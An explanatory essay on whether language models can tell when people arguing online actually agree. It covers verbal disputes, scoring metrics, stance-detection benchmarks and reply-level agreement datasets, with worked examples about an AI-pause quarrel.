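# Can language models reliably detect when people in online arguments actually agree?

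## What it means for people who are arguing to agree

People who argue online sometimes hold the same position without realising it. One may have misread the other, or they may be using a word such as "ban" or "safe" in different senses. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read thousands of these exchanges, and researchers have tried using them to detect agreement, summarise public debate and mediate between opponents. Whether they succeed depends on what counts as agreement, which everyday speech doesn't define precisely.

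Suppose A posts that AI development should be paused, B replies that it must not be stopped, and the two trade a dozen angry comments. Somebody then asks each of them separately some narrower questions. Both say that a company should need a government licence before it starts one of the very largest training runs, the computations that produce a new model, and that the state should not ban the AI products people already use. By "paused", A meant that nobody should begin a giant run without permission. B thought A wanted to switch off chatbots, and was arguing against that.

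This is a *false disagreement*, in which two people argue as opponents about a question they would answer the same way if asked carefully. B wrongly attributed to A a wish to ban existing products. A view that one person in an argument wrongly attributes to another is a *misattributed position*. A and B were also *talking past one another*, which means arguing while using a key term in different senses or answering different questions.

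The three often but do not always occur together. If B had opposed licences as well, B would still have misattributed a position to A, but the disagreement would have been real. People can also talk past one another without using an ambiguous word. In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Cohnitz (2020) describes a couple who quarrel over whether to spend Saturday at a football match or the theatre. One thinks they are still deciding about Saturday, but the other is now arguing about how the first makes plans in general, so no concession about Saturday will end the quarrel. Cohnitz's own definition excludes such cases because it covers only differences of meaning, though he grants that ordinary usage includes them.

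There is some evidence that these things happen outside invented examples. *Unnecessarily divided* (Kardas, Nordgren and Rucker, 2026) reports studies of conversations between people with opposing attitudes, including one study about "cancel culture". Young (2025), who summarised the work for the British Psychological Society, reports that the partners in that study put their difference down to a fundamental disagreement about cancel culture, when it came more from their thinking of different cases. When the researchers gave them other cases to discuss, they tended to find unexpected agreement. So people who take opposite sides of a slogan can judge particular cases alike. The study does not show how many online arguments are like this, since its conversations were civil and its participants had signed up to talk.

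More research exists on misattribution, most of it American. According to *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, several studies find that people consistently think the other party's supporters hold more extreme policy positions than they do. Researchers have usually measured this by asking what a typical Republican, for example, believes. *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization* argues that such a question mixes a judgement about opinions with feelings about the group. Being wrong about a typical Republican is also a different error from misreading the person who just posted a reply.

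### Four combinations

People can also seem to agree when they don't. Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, imagines two prime ministers discussing events in a third country. One, who approves of the events, says that they demand "a strong signal", meaning economic benefits. The other agrees, but has sanctions in mind. In a *hidden disagreement* like this, people believe that they agree but would answer a precise question differently.

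| | They would give the same answer | They would give different answers |
|---|---|---|
| **They argue as opponents** | False disagreement | Real disagreement |
| **They think they agree** | Real agreement | Hidden disagreement |

Naess (2005) starts *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement* with the simplest case in the bottom row, in which one person makes a statement and another nods or says "certainly". This response shows that the second person accepts something, but not whether it is what the first person meant.

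Koch argues that hidden disagreement is harder to catch than false disagreement. Two colleagues might agree to "biweekly" meetings, one meaning twice a week and the other every second week, and find out only when one of them misses a meeting. If they had thought they disagreed, they would have kept talking and probably discovered the mistake. But his argument concerns people who must act together. Strangers in a comment thread don't have to, so they have less reason to clear up a false disagreement, and it may last just as long as a hidden one.

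### The same answer to the same question

Koch distinguishes agreement, a state in which two people's attitudes match, from accord, an exchange in which they voice matching attitudes. Whether people in an argument *actually* agree is a question about the state. A workable definition is that two people agree on a question if they would give the same answer to it when it is worded precisely and they understand its terms the same way.

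This requires that they be answering the same question. Under Koch's test, they are answering different questions if one person's answer can be coherently combined with both the other person's answer and its denial. "The largest runs need a licence" is coherent with both "existing products stay on sale" and "existing products must go". So A's and B's demands, once spelled out, answered different questions and did not contradict each other.

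Agreement is therefore partial. A and B agree about licences and about existing products, but they may disagree about how large a training run must be before it needs a licence, or about who should issue it. Agreement also depends on which questions are asked, and so on who chooses them. Vague questions make agreement easy to find, since nearly every disputant will say that AI should be safe, but detailed enough questions will divide any two people. A fair question must bear on what the disputants were arguing about, and a sincere opponent must be able to give the opposite answer.

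Two people can give the same answer to a yes-or-no question and still differ in how sure they are. One may be certain that the climate is changing, while another thinks it only probable. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo had 238 American adults place their own beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, then rate how much they disagreed with invented characters whose beliefs fell elsewhere on the scale. The ratings followed the gap between the two beliefs, but they also depended significantly on other things, such as how extreme the beliefs were. So asking people how much they disagree with somebody measures something different from asking both people the same question and comparing their answers.

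### Barring the contested word

Philosophers have long worried about disputes that arise from the meaning of a word. In William James's example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means.

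Because people are often bad at defining their own terms, Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require definitions. One bars the contested word, then looks for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that is part of the original dispute and that the parties still disagree about for reasons other than wording. The dispute has some substance if such a sentence exists and is wholly verbal if none does. As a rough check that the new sentence is part of the original dispute, Chalmers asks whether agreeing that it is true, or agreeing that it is false, would lead reasonable parties to agree on the original sentence. If the disagreement over the new sentence may itself depend on the meaning of a word, one repeats the test with that word.

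If people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet can't use the word "planet", for instance, it is hard to find anything left for them to dispute. Two philosophers arguing about free will without using that phrase may still disagree about whether people are morally responsible in a world where earlier causes fix every event. Or they may agree about how much responsibility such a world allows, in which case they were disagreeing about what the phrase means.

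A and B may not use the words "pause" and "stop". A now has to say that no company should begin a run above a certain size without a licence, and B accepts this. Suppose B adds that any company that pays the fee should get the licence, and A objects. Then the original dispute was partly verbal, and the procedure has led them to the claim that the rest of the dispute depends on.

Two of Chalmers's qualifications matter for automating this. First, whether a dispute is verbal depends on the two people and what they already agree about, so it can't be determined from the sentence alone. A and B may disagree only about what the words in "AI development should be paused" mean, while two other people arguing over the same sentence disagree about policy. Second, the choice of word sometimes has consequences, as "murder" does in court. Sundell and Plunkett call one kind of quarrel over words *metalinguistic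 negotiation*, in which speakers contest how to use a word without asserting conflicting things. If A and B care whether the public comes to call a licence scheme a "pause", a program that reported that they agreed would be right about the policy but would miss their disagreement over the word.

The test can err in both directions. Chalmers concedes that a language may have too few words for the test to work. If "good" were a language's only moral word, barring it would leave nobody able to state a moral dispute, and a substantive dispute would look verbal. Cohnitz raises the opposite problem. Borrowing a case from Chalmers, he imagines humans and Martians looking at two apples on a table. The humans count two objects and the Martians three, because Martians also count the pair. Even with separate words for the two ways of counting, each side may go on insisting that only its own objects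 *really* exist, because each has a basic concept of existence that the other cannot acquire. The disagreement survives the barring of the word, so it counts as substantive under the test, but Cohnitz holds that the two sides are still talking past one another.

The objection is weak in disputes about licences and training runs, which have little to do with basic concepts of existence. It is stronger when a dispute depends on words like "conscious" or "harm", which are hard to replace with plainer ones.

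### Asking the disputants

To apply Chalmers's test, someone has to put the reworded sentences to the disputants themselves and use their replies as evidence. A transcript is only indirect evidence, because people write for an audience, leave out conditions they take for granted, and post when something has provoked them.

*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compares the survey answers of 1,129 people with the positions that human annotators read in their tweets. The participants had volunteered their Twitter handles in a long-running American survey, and the comparison covered Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and vaccines. Excluding neutral survey answers, around 30% of the users whom annotators labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in the survey. People who gave neutral survey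 answers were almost never labelled neutral from their tweets. Some tweets did not make the user's position clear. For example, a parent worn out by teaching children at home might share a joke about it and still support the lockdown.

Time explains part of the gap between the tweets and the surveys, because many of the tweets came well after the surveys, and some people who had first refused a vaccine later took one. But two surveys of the same person matched better than a survey and a tweet did, whatever the interval between them, so time can't explain all of it. The surveys were also imperfect, since they measured support for masks by how closely respondents followed the guidance on wearing them. Still, five of the researchers annotated the tweets carefully, so a program that reads as well as a person would produce the same gap.

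Self-reports also have a weakness, because asking people what they think can change their answer. Young describes ten-minute conversations that softened people's attitudes for at least a week. If two disputants give matching answers after talking with a mediator, they may have agreed all along, or the mediator may have brought them together. The sound procedure is to ask each disputant the same precise question separately, before either has seen the other's answer, and to check that both understood its terms. Most benchmarks use an easier method, scoring a program against labels that other people gave the text rather than against what the writers believe.

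### Scoring a detector

Suppose researchers question the people in 100 online arguments and find 10 false disagreements. A program that has read only the transcripts flags 8 arguments as false disagreements, including 6 of the 10.

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real: 6 out of 8, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the program flags: 6 out of 10, or 0.60. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that falls sharply when either is low:

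F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

Accuracy would make the program look better than it is. The program is correct on 94 of every 100 arguments, but one that never flagged anything would be correct on 90. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each label. The program's F1 for the label "not a false disagreement" is about 0.97, which raises its macro-F1 to about 0.82. That is well above its F1 for false disagreements, which are the cases that matter.

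*Annotator agreement* is how often people labelling the same text choose the same label. If the two lists came from two annotators, one flagging 10 arguments and the other 8, with 6 in common, the annotators would agree on 94 of the 100. Since both leave most arguments unflagged, they would agree on about 84 by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63.

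What these scores mean depends on where the "real" cases come from. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used writers' own labels as the correct answers. 123 American social-media users labeled the emotions in their own posts, and other people and five language models then labeled the same posts. Macro-F1 was 0.28 for annotators unlike the writer in age, gender or race, 0.32 for those who matched on all three, and 0.40 for the models. These figures do not carry over to arguments, because choosing among 27 emotions is harder than saying yes or no to a policy, and the models date from 2024. The order is still of interest, because the models matched the writers' labels somewhat better than other people did, though both did poorly.

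Annotators can agree with one another and still be wrong. In the Twitter study, they agreed on almost every tweet when both felt very confident. On lockdown tweets where neither felt very confident, agreement fell to 0.40 on a chance-corrected score much like kappa. False disagreements are likely to be found among texts like these, where the writer's position is not explicit. Agreement between models is even weaker evidence that a judgement is correct. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models' judgements of whether an argument changes a belief. The models' kappas with one another ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, well above their agreement with people, so several models that agree about a pair of disputants may only be making the same mistake.

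## Classifying one person's stance on a stated claim

A program could look for a false disagreement by taking one precise claim, working out what each disputant thinks of it, and comparing the two answers. Computer scientists have long studied the middle step, which they call *stance detection*: labelling a text as for, against or neutral toward a stated target. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, write the task as a function of a target *t* and a text *u*:

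label = f(t, u), where the label is favour, against or neutral

The target can be a thing, such as "nuclear power", or a whole claim, such as "the largest training runs should need a licence". The label records the writer's stance on the target, not the mood of the text. Someone who writes "I was delighted when the court threw out the licensing law" is cheerful but opposes licences.

Replies often mean little by themselves. If a comment consists of "I've been telling people that for a year", a reader has to look at the comment above it to know what "that" is. The conversational version of the task therefore adds the earlier turns:

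label = f(t, (s, u), H)

Here *u* is the latest turn, *s* is its author, and *H* is the list of earlier turns with their speakers. The program uses *H* only to interpret *u*. It labels the stance *s* takes in *u* toward the target, not whether *s* agrees with the comment that *u* answers.

Li and colleagues label a text neutral if it has no discernible stance, is about something else, only reports information, or is too ambiguous to place. So a neutral label does not mean the writer is undecided. In the quarrel about pausing AI development, B's angry posts about switching off chatbots take no position on licences for giant training runs, so neutral is the correct label for them, even though B supports licences when asked. A program could therefore label every text correctly and still miss the agreement.

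The border between neutral and against also depends on the researchers' definitions. A prompt in *Not All or None* (2026), a study of stance in conversations, tells the model to answer "against" if a speaker opposes, criticises or questions the target, so a person who only asks how a licence would work may count as an opponent. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) classified Reddit posts about data centres. Their rules label a post as against if it raises concerns about water, electricity, cost or health, and as in favour if it mentions a benefit. Two residents who would both accept a data centre if it used little water could therefore get opposite labels if one posted about the water and the other about the tax revenue. Koyama and colleagues found 2.6 posts against for every post in favour, and some of that gap may come from people who had concerns but did not oppose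 data centres.

### How well current models do

Li and colleagues ran five models on two tests without any training or worked examples for the task. VAST has 3,006 English test items, each a text paired with a target. ZS-CSD has 2,584 Chinese conversation items about 45 targets, none of which appear in its training examples. Four of the models were general-purpose. The fifth, Jev, is a *decision model*, which picks from a fixed list of answers and does not write text. For comparison, they trained two small Qwen models on each test's training examples. The scores are macro-F1 in percent, and the last column counts the conversation items on which a model confused "for" with "against".

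| Model | VAST | ZS-CSD | ZS-CSD, targets that are noun phrases | ZS-CSD, targets that are claims | For/against reversals on ZS-CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 101 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 | 63.5 | 55.3 | 373 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 275 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 48.6 | 462 |
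| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the task | 79.9 | 60.9 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The models perform similarly on single English texts, and a small model trained for the task beats all of them. On conversations, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 5 lead the other three by about 14 points or more. The best system in the 2025 paper that introduced ZS-CSD had reached only 43.8%. GPT-5.6 still does worse on longer conversations, scoring 79.7 on those with two turns and 68.2 on those with six or more.

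All five models did worse when the target was a claim than when it was a noun phrase. Li and colleagues suggest this is because claims contain negations and conditions that a program has to read exactly. Comparing people's positions requires claims, however, because two people can both favour "AI regulation" and want entirely different laws.

The strongest models rarely mistake one side for the other. GPT-5.6 made 655 errors on the conversations, and only 35 of them confused for with against. In the other 620, it disagreed with the annotators over whether a text was neutral. Its F1 was 58.7 for neutral, 82.7 for favour and 79.5 for against, and Sonnet 5 was also weakest on neutral. On VAST, however, neutral was GPT-5.6's best label, with an F1 of 82.1.

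These models can probably do better than the tests show. Li and colleagues turned off the general-purpose models' ability to reason before answering. They also sent GPT-5.6 up to 100 items per request and Sonnet 5 up to 25, telling both to treat each item separately, while the other three models received one item at a time.

More capable models are not clearly better at classifying stance. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested newer models on 18 labelling tasks, using the same items on which other researchers had tested GPT-4 in 2023. The best 2026 model beat GPT-4's score on 16 of the tasks. Stance was one of the two exceptions. GPT-4 had scored 76.0, and the best newer score was 75.8, from Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 73.0, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 68.8 and Claude Opus 5 reached 65.5, below the much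 cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 at 70.5. The test has at most 500 items, so gaps of two or three points mean little, but three years of progress should have produced a larger gain than that. One explanation is that the labels limit the scores, because a model gets no credit for reading more carefully than the annotators did.

The wording of the prompt also affects scores. *MoPrO-SD* (Sabbaghan, Gyawali et al., 2026) used a program to rewrite the prompts for five openly downloadable models without changing the models. On tweets about gun control, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, improved from a macro-F1 of 39.6 to 59.7. Llama 3.3, which already did well on another set of tweets, gained about one point there. A published score therefore measures a model together with its prompt, and a weak model's score may reflect the prompt more than the model.

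### Indirect language

People in arguments use sarcasm, hint, and attack a neighbouring subject. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, built an index of how much a reader must infer to label a text. It rates each text from 0 to 4 on seven points:

- whether the text names the target
- whether it is mainly about the target
- how indirectly it expresses a stance
- how much background knowledge it needs
- whether it depends on the surrounding conversation
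- how contestable the right label is
- whether its tone and its stance point in different directions

The index combines the average rating with the highest one:

SICI = 0.65 × (average rating / 4) + 0.35 × (highest rating / 4)

The index includes the second term because one severe difficulty can be enough to make a text too hard for a reader. A text rated 1 on six points and 4 on the seventh averages only 1.43, but its index is 0.58, in the middle of the scale.

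Niu and Zhang used 1,960 texts, from VAST and the older SemEval tweet collection, that annotators had judged to take a definite side. Accuracy was 75.5% on texts with an index below 0.45, 60.5% between 0.45 and 0.70, and 32.3% above that. On easier tweets, the models tended to label too many writers as against. On the hardest, they too often chose neutral, and GPT-4o-mini gave that label to 75% of tweets with an index above 0.8. GPT-4o did much better than GPT-4o-mini in the middle of the scale, but it labeled tweets between 0.7 and 0.8 neutral even more often.

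The same study helps to explain why neutral was easy to predict on VAST. Among texts that neither named the target nor stayed on its subject, annotators had labelled 97% of those in VAST neutral, but only 50% of the SemEval tweets. Being off topic was therefore a strong sign of neutrality in VAST. In an argument, however, an off-topic post may well imply a stance, as B's posts about chatbots may imply one on licences.

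More elaborate prompts did not improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the hardest cases. On 187 SemEval tweets with an index of at least 0.70, a plain prompt gave 58.3% accuracy, which includes tweets correctly labelled neutral. Accuracy was 57.8% with Wikipedia passages added, and 47.1% both with worked examples and with several copies of the model debating the answer. Niu and Zhang think the missing information is often in the surrounding conversation or in what the writer was reacting to, rather than in the text itself.

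All four models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are out of date, though the flat scores in the later comparison suggest the task is still difficult. A language model assigned the index's ratings and no person checked them, although two other models largely agreed with it on a sample of 200 texts. The index predicts average accuracy for groups of texts well, but for single texts its correlation with a correct label is only −0.24.

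### Cues about the writer

A model may also infer a stance from how somebody writes. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, using posts from existing stance collections. They grouped tweets by a program's estimate of whether each was in African American English or Standard American English. They grouped other posts by reading difficulty, from easy to very difficult, using a formula based on sentence length and syllables. Five models then labelled the posts as for or against. Among posts with the same true stance, they checked whether a model identified that stance less often in one group than in the others.

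A post's readability sometimes affected how well the models recognised its stance. Most of them were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana when the post was simply written, and for Mistral, a small model, the recognition rate was as much as 40 percentage points lower than for other posts. Averaged over all topics, the gap between readability groups ranged from 7 points for Llama to 20 for Falcon, another small model, with GPT-3.5 at 8.

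The paper's abstract reports that models associate African American English with opposition to Donald Trump, but the detailed results show very little dialect bias. That association came from one small model, FLAN, and the comparison used 339 tweets in each dialect. All five models are old or small, so the size of these effects in current models is unknown.

If the readability effect persists, it would especially distort comparisons between two people. Two opponents of marijuana could receive different labels for the same view because one writes short, plain sentences and the other writes long, formal ones, and a program would then report a disagreement where there was none.

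In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) found that showing a model other tweets by the same person did not reliably help it classify that person's stance. They tested four models on four sets of tweets. Adding ten of the person's other tweets to the prompt raised macro-F1 by about 4 points on tweets about COVID-19 measures, made no difference on SemEval, and lowered it by about 3 points on tweets about company mergers. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the extra tweets lowered the score by 5 points on SemEval and 6 on the merger tweets. The models could not reliably separate the relevant tweets from the rest. A short description of the target, written by GPT-4o-mini, helped more often, raising the score by 5 points on SemEval, though it did not help on a German collection when the prompt had no worked examples.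 For comparing people in an argument, stating the claim carefully therefore seems more likely to help than collecting their other posts.

### Texts that also divide people

Some errors do not really come from the model. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and gave the same written instructions to 13 models and three human coders, the researchers themselves. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text concerns taxes, and none was stance detection as such.

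They set one coder aside, checked whether the other two agreed, and compared each model with the coder they had set aside. In the seven studies with more consistent coders, the models matched that coder on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and on 66% when they differed. In the seven less consistent studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. There were only two possible answers, so when the other two differed, the coder set aside always agreed with one of them, forming a majority. The 66% is therefore also how often the models sided with the majority on texts that divided the three coders, compared with 50% for random guessing.

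The models also disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts the humans disagreed on, so disagreement among models is a fairly good sign that a text is unclear. For one study, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale. Most of the recent models also improved, but two of the weakest got worse.

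Agreement on stance labels varies in the same way. Two reviewers of the data-centre posts, who had written the rules together, reached a kappa of 0.786, and the best of the four models Koyama and colleagues tested reached 83% of that level. People agreed less on a more bitter subject. In Khare, Shin and Singhal's (2026) *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, two coders labelled comments on the conflict, and their kappas were only 0.52 and 0.56. Recent models scored about 0.72 to 0.73 against the study's reference labels, averaged over sentiment and stance toward each country. A model can therefore match the reference labels better than two careful people match each other, even though those labels may be only one of several defensible readings.

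### From one label to two

GPT-5.6 labelled 78.5% of the VAST items correctly. Suppose it labels both disputants with that accuracy, and that an error on one has no connection with an error on the other. The chance that both labels are right is

0.785 × 0.785 ≈ 0.62

Exactly one label is wrong in about 34% of pairs, and both are wrong in about 5%. At the model's 74.7% accuracy on the Chinese conversations, both labels would be right in 56% of pairs. To get both right in 90% of pairs, a program would need about 95% accuracy on each person.

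The independence assumption is doubtful. The same model reads both disputants on the same claim in the same thread, so a vague claim or missing context makes both labels hard, and the work on human coders suggests that errors cluster on unclear texts. Both labels would be right 78.5% of the time if every error fell on the same pairs, and 57% of the time if errors never coincided. Clustering raises the share of pairs with both labels right, but it puts the errors in the exchanges where people are most likely to be misreading each other.

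A program that compares two people's labels can sometimes reach the right verdict even if one label is wrong. When two people really differ and the program misreads one of them as neutral, the labels still don't match, so it doesn't report a false disagreement. To report one wrongly, it would usually have to reverse one of the labels, which GPT-5.6 seldom does. But when two people really agree, misreading either one as neutral hides their agreement. A program built this way would therefore mostly fail by missing false disagreements, provided the claim was the right one.

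Checking some labels by hand would help. In *B-CARE*, Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026) had a second model rate the evidence for each possible label without seeing the first model's choice, then ranked the first model's labels by how strongly the ratings favoured a different label. The riskiest 20% contained 41% of the errors. When the labels were ranked by the first model's own probabilities instead, the riskiest 20% contained 37%. If the 41% result carried over to GPT-5.6 and a person corrected every error in the riskiest 20%, the model's accuracy would rise from 78.5% to about 87%, and the share of pairs with both labels right would rise from 62% to about 76%.

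How much to trust a detector's flags depends on how common false disagreements are. Suppose that 10% of arguments are false disagreements, and that a detector flags 80% of them but also 20% of the real disagreements. In 1,000 arguments, it would flag 80 of the 100 false disagreements and 180 of the 900 real ones, so only 80 of its 260 flags (31%) would be correct. The table keeps recall at 80% and varies the share of false disagreements and the rate at which real ones are flagged.

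| Share of quarrels that are false disagreements | Alarms that are right, if the detector flags 20% of real disagreements | Alarms that are right, if it flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 25% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% |

The 31% figure may be good enough if an alarm only prompts somebody to ask both people a precise question, but it is far too low for a program that announces to a thread that two opponents agree.

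The 10% is an assumption, and recall and the false alarm rate are unlikely to stay fixed. Recall should fall where people write indirectly, and the false alarm rate should rise as the claim gets vaguer, no matter how good the model is.

Every figure here also assumes that the annotators' label matches the writer's real stance. In the Twitter comparison by Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, about 30% of the people whom careful readers labelled pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given the opposite answer in a survey. If these mismatches are independent, two people who share one of these labels would both have given the answer it implies in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and both the opposite answer in 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree in about 58% of pairs. A program that reproduced the readers' labels perfectly would report agreement in every pair.

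## Classifying replies and mapping the arguments people use

A program that compares two people's stances must be given the claim they are arguing about. *Reply-level agreement detection* avoids this requirement by labeling a reply as agreeing with the comment it answers, disagreeing with it, or neutral toward it. Because the label describes how one person's words relate to another's, the task seems closer to finding out whether the two people agree.

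For *DEBAGREEMENT*, Pougué-Biyong, Semenova and colleagues (2021) collected 42,894 pairs of comments and replies from five Reddit forums, covering Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter, and the Democratic and Republican parties. The data company Scale AI supplied 529 annotators, who took short courses on the politics involved. They saw the name of the forum, the post that opened the thread, the comment and the reply, and chose between agree, neutral, disagree and unsure. Three to five annotators labelled each pair, and the researchers used the majority label. They dropped 6,246 pairs that were labelled unsure or on which fewer than two thirds of the annotators agreed. Annotators were unanimous on only 33% of pairs.

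The collection leaves out the later stages of arguments. The researchers noticed that long exchanges between people with different opinions often turned into insults with little substance, so they kept only replies to comments that directly answered the opening post. They also removed comments of fewer than 10 or more than 100 words. If two people argued for a dozen comments without noticing that they agreed, the collection would include at most their first exchange.

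Models that predate ChatGPT labelled between 62% and 64% of the pairs correctly. BERT, a small language model Google released in 2018, reached 62.4% on the Brexit forum, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 35.4%. It did worst on neutral replies, labelling only 44% of them correctly and splitting the rest equally between agree and disagree.

One reply that BERT misclassified shows how people can partly agree. The first commenter wrote that the British government knew the economy needed immigrants but was playing to xenophobic voters. The second agreed that the government knew this, but suspected from Theresa May's policies that its members had something against immigrants personally. BERT labelled the reply "agree", while the annotators chose "neutral". Neither label shows that the two people agree on one claim and differ on another.

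Pougué-Biyong and colleagues also trained BERT on only one half of each comment-reply pair. On the Brexit forum, it was 38.1% accurate with the comment alone and 60.7% accurate with the reply alone, less than two points below its score with both. So BERT could usually label a reply without seeing the comment it answered. Since it couldn't compare the two positions that way, it must have relied mostly on how people word agreement and disagreement.

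### Why models misjudge neutral replies

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, give two reasons for language models' errors on this task. First, models apply the label "neutral" differently from the annotators. A model given only the names of the three labels has to guess whether a question, a joke or a bare fact counts as neutral. Second, a model trained on examples may pick up features that happen to accompany a label in those examples but are irrelevant to the right answer.

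They address the first problem by adding a list of the kinds of neutral reply to the model's prompt. To make the list, they showed GPT-4o about 50 pairs that annotators had labelled neutral, one at a time. For each pair, GPT-4o either matched the reply to a kind already on the list or added a new one. The researchers then removed kinds that appeared in fewer than 3% of cases. Five remained: replies that ask a question, describe something without judging it, supply a fact, speculate, or express a feeling without taking a side.

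For the second problem, they trained a small model, Qwen-7B, with GPT-4o as its teacher:

1. GPT-4o works out a label for each training pair and explains its reasoning. Where the label is right, Qwen learns to write the same explanation.
2. Where GPT-4o's label is wrong, as happened in about 22% of cases, it receives the correct label and writes a critique of its mistake. Qwen learns to write these critiques.
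3. GPT-4o rewrites each reply in three versions, one that agrees, one that disagrees and one that is neutral, changing as little else as it can. Qwen learns to label the versions. Since the same comment now comes with all three kinds of reply, its topic no longer helps to predict the label.
4. Qwen learns to label the original replies.

The whole process used 1,000 training pairs and cost about $14 in GPT-4o fees. The table gives the F1 score for each label and their average, in percent. StanceRel is an earlier system that also uses a map of which users reply to which others.

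| Method | Agree | Disagree | Neutral | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no training, label names only | 82.9 | 84.7 | 33.4 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o, with a sentence describing each label | 84.0 | 84.4 | 49.6 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o, with the list of neutral kinds | 84.7 | 85.2 | 52.6 | 74.2 |
| StanceRel | 87.2 | 87.3 | 63.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen-7B, ordinary training | 86.4 | 87.7 | 62.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen-7B, all four steps | 88.3 | 90.1 | 66.5 | 81.6 |

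The results support the first explanation. A sentence describing each label raised GPT-4o's score on neutral by 16 points and hardly changed its scores on the other two labels. The longer list added only three more points, so most of the benefit came from giving any definition. The elaborate training helped less, raising scores by under three points over ordinary training.

Easier data accounts for much of the large gap between these scores and the 62% to 64% of 2021. Liu and colleagues kept only the 16,723 pairs whose labels the annotators' confidence scores best supported. This removed many of the neutral replies, whose share fell from 29% to about 20% on the Brexit forum and from 22% to 12% on the Democratic one. RoBERTa, an older model tested in both studies, labelled 63% to 64% of pairs correctly in the first and 78% in the second.

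People do not find the task easy either. Liu and colleagues asked 12 computer science students to label 20 of the pairs, and the students matched the reference labels 64% of the time. The trained Qwen model matched 86% of the labels on its own, much larger test set. Twenty pairs are too few for a close comparison, but the model probably predicts the annotators' choices better than an ordinary reader does.

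The model also worked on new subjects. When Liu and colleagues trained it on four forums and tested it on the fifth, its macro-F1 averaged about 81, ranging from 78.7 on Brexit to 83.0 on the Republican forum. Phrases such as "exactly this" and "are you joking?" mean much the same in an argument about Brexit as in one about the climate. This would explain why the model does so well on new subjects, but it is also a reason to doubt that it has learned anything about what people want.

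### Why a correct label can hide agreement

Suppose A and B are arguing online about pausing AI development, and B replies to A's post, "Great, so my mum loses the app that reads her letters to her. Do you people ever think?" Any careful annotator would label this reply "disagree", and a model that does the same is right. Yet A and B would agree about licences and existing products if someone asked them.

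The label records the attitude that a reply expresses toward a comment, not how either person would answer a precise question. If a classifier correctly labels 100 replies "disagree", and 10 of them come from pairs of people who would give the same answer if asked, the labels can't separate those 10 from the other 90. More accurate labelling wouldn't help, because all 100 labels are already correct. Flagging every reply as a false disagreement would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, and flagging none would give a recall of 0.

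Hidden disagreement goes undetected in the same way. If one person writes that AI must be safe and another answers "exactly", the right label is "agree", even if the first means that chatbots should not swear and the second means that nobody should build more capable models. The label may not even concern an opinion. In an example Liu and colleagues give of their model's reasoning, a commenter born in 1990 joked that news of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol would have made them cry and soil themselves at the time, and another replied that this was pretty much their own reaction when they watched it live. The model labelled the reply "agree", which seems right but reveals almost nothing about either person's politics.

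So a high score on DEBAGREEMENT is no evidence that a model can find false disagreements. The labels are still useful for identifying people who are arguing as opponents, which a false disagreement also requires. Liu and colleagues' best model found 93% of the replies labelled "disagree", and it was right 88% of the time when it predicted that label. To tell false disagreements from real ones, a program would need other evidence of what each person wants.

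### Agreement between simulated experts

In *Finding Common Ground*, Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) claim to have gone further, from single replies to whole debates. They simulated a decision conference, a meeting in which a facilitator helps experts settle on a recommendation. Two language models debated three questions from a real conference on drug policy, while another acted as moderator. After each round, a judge model decided whether the debaters agreed. If they did, the moderator moved on; otherwise, the debate continued. Six models served as the judge in turn.

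Heller and colleagues had GPT-4 score five decisions by each judge on a ten-point scale. GPT-4's own decisions averaged 10, those of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 70B both averaged 9.6, and Mixtral's averaged 2. The researchers conclude that language models can "reliably detect agreement".

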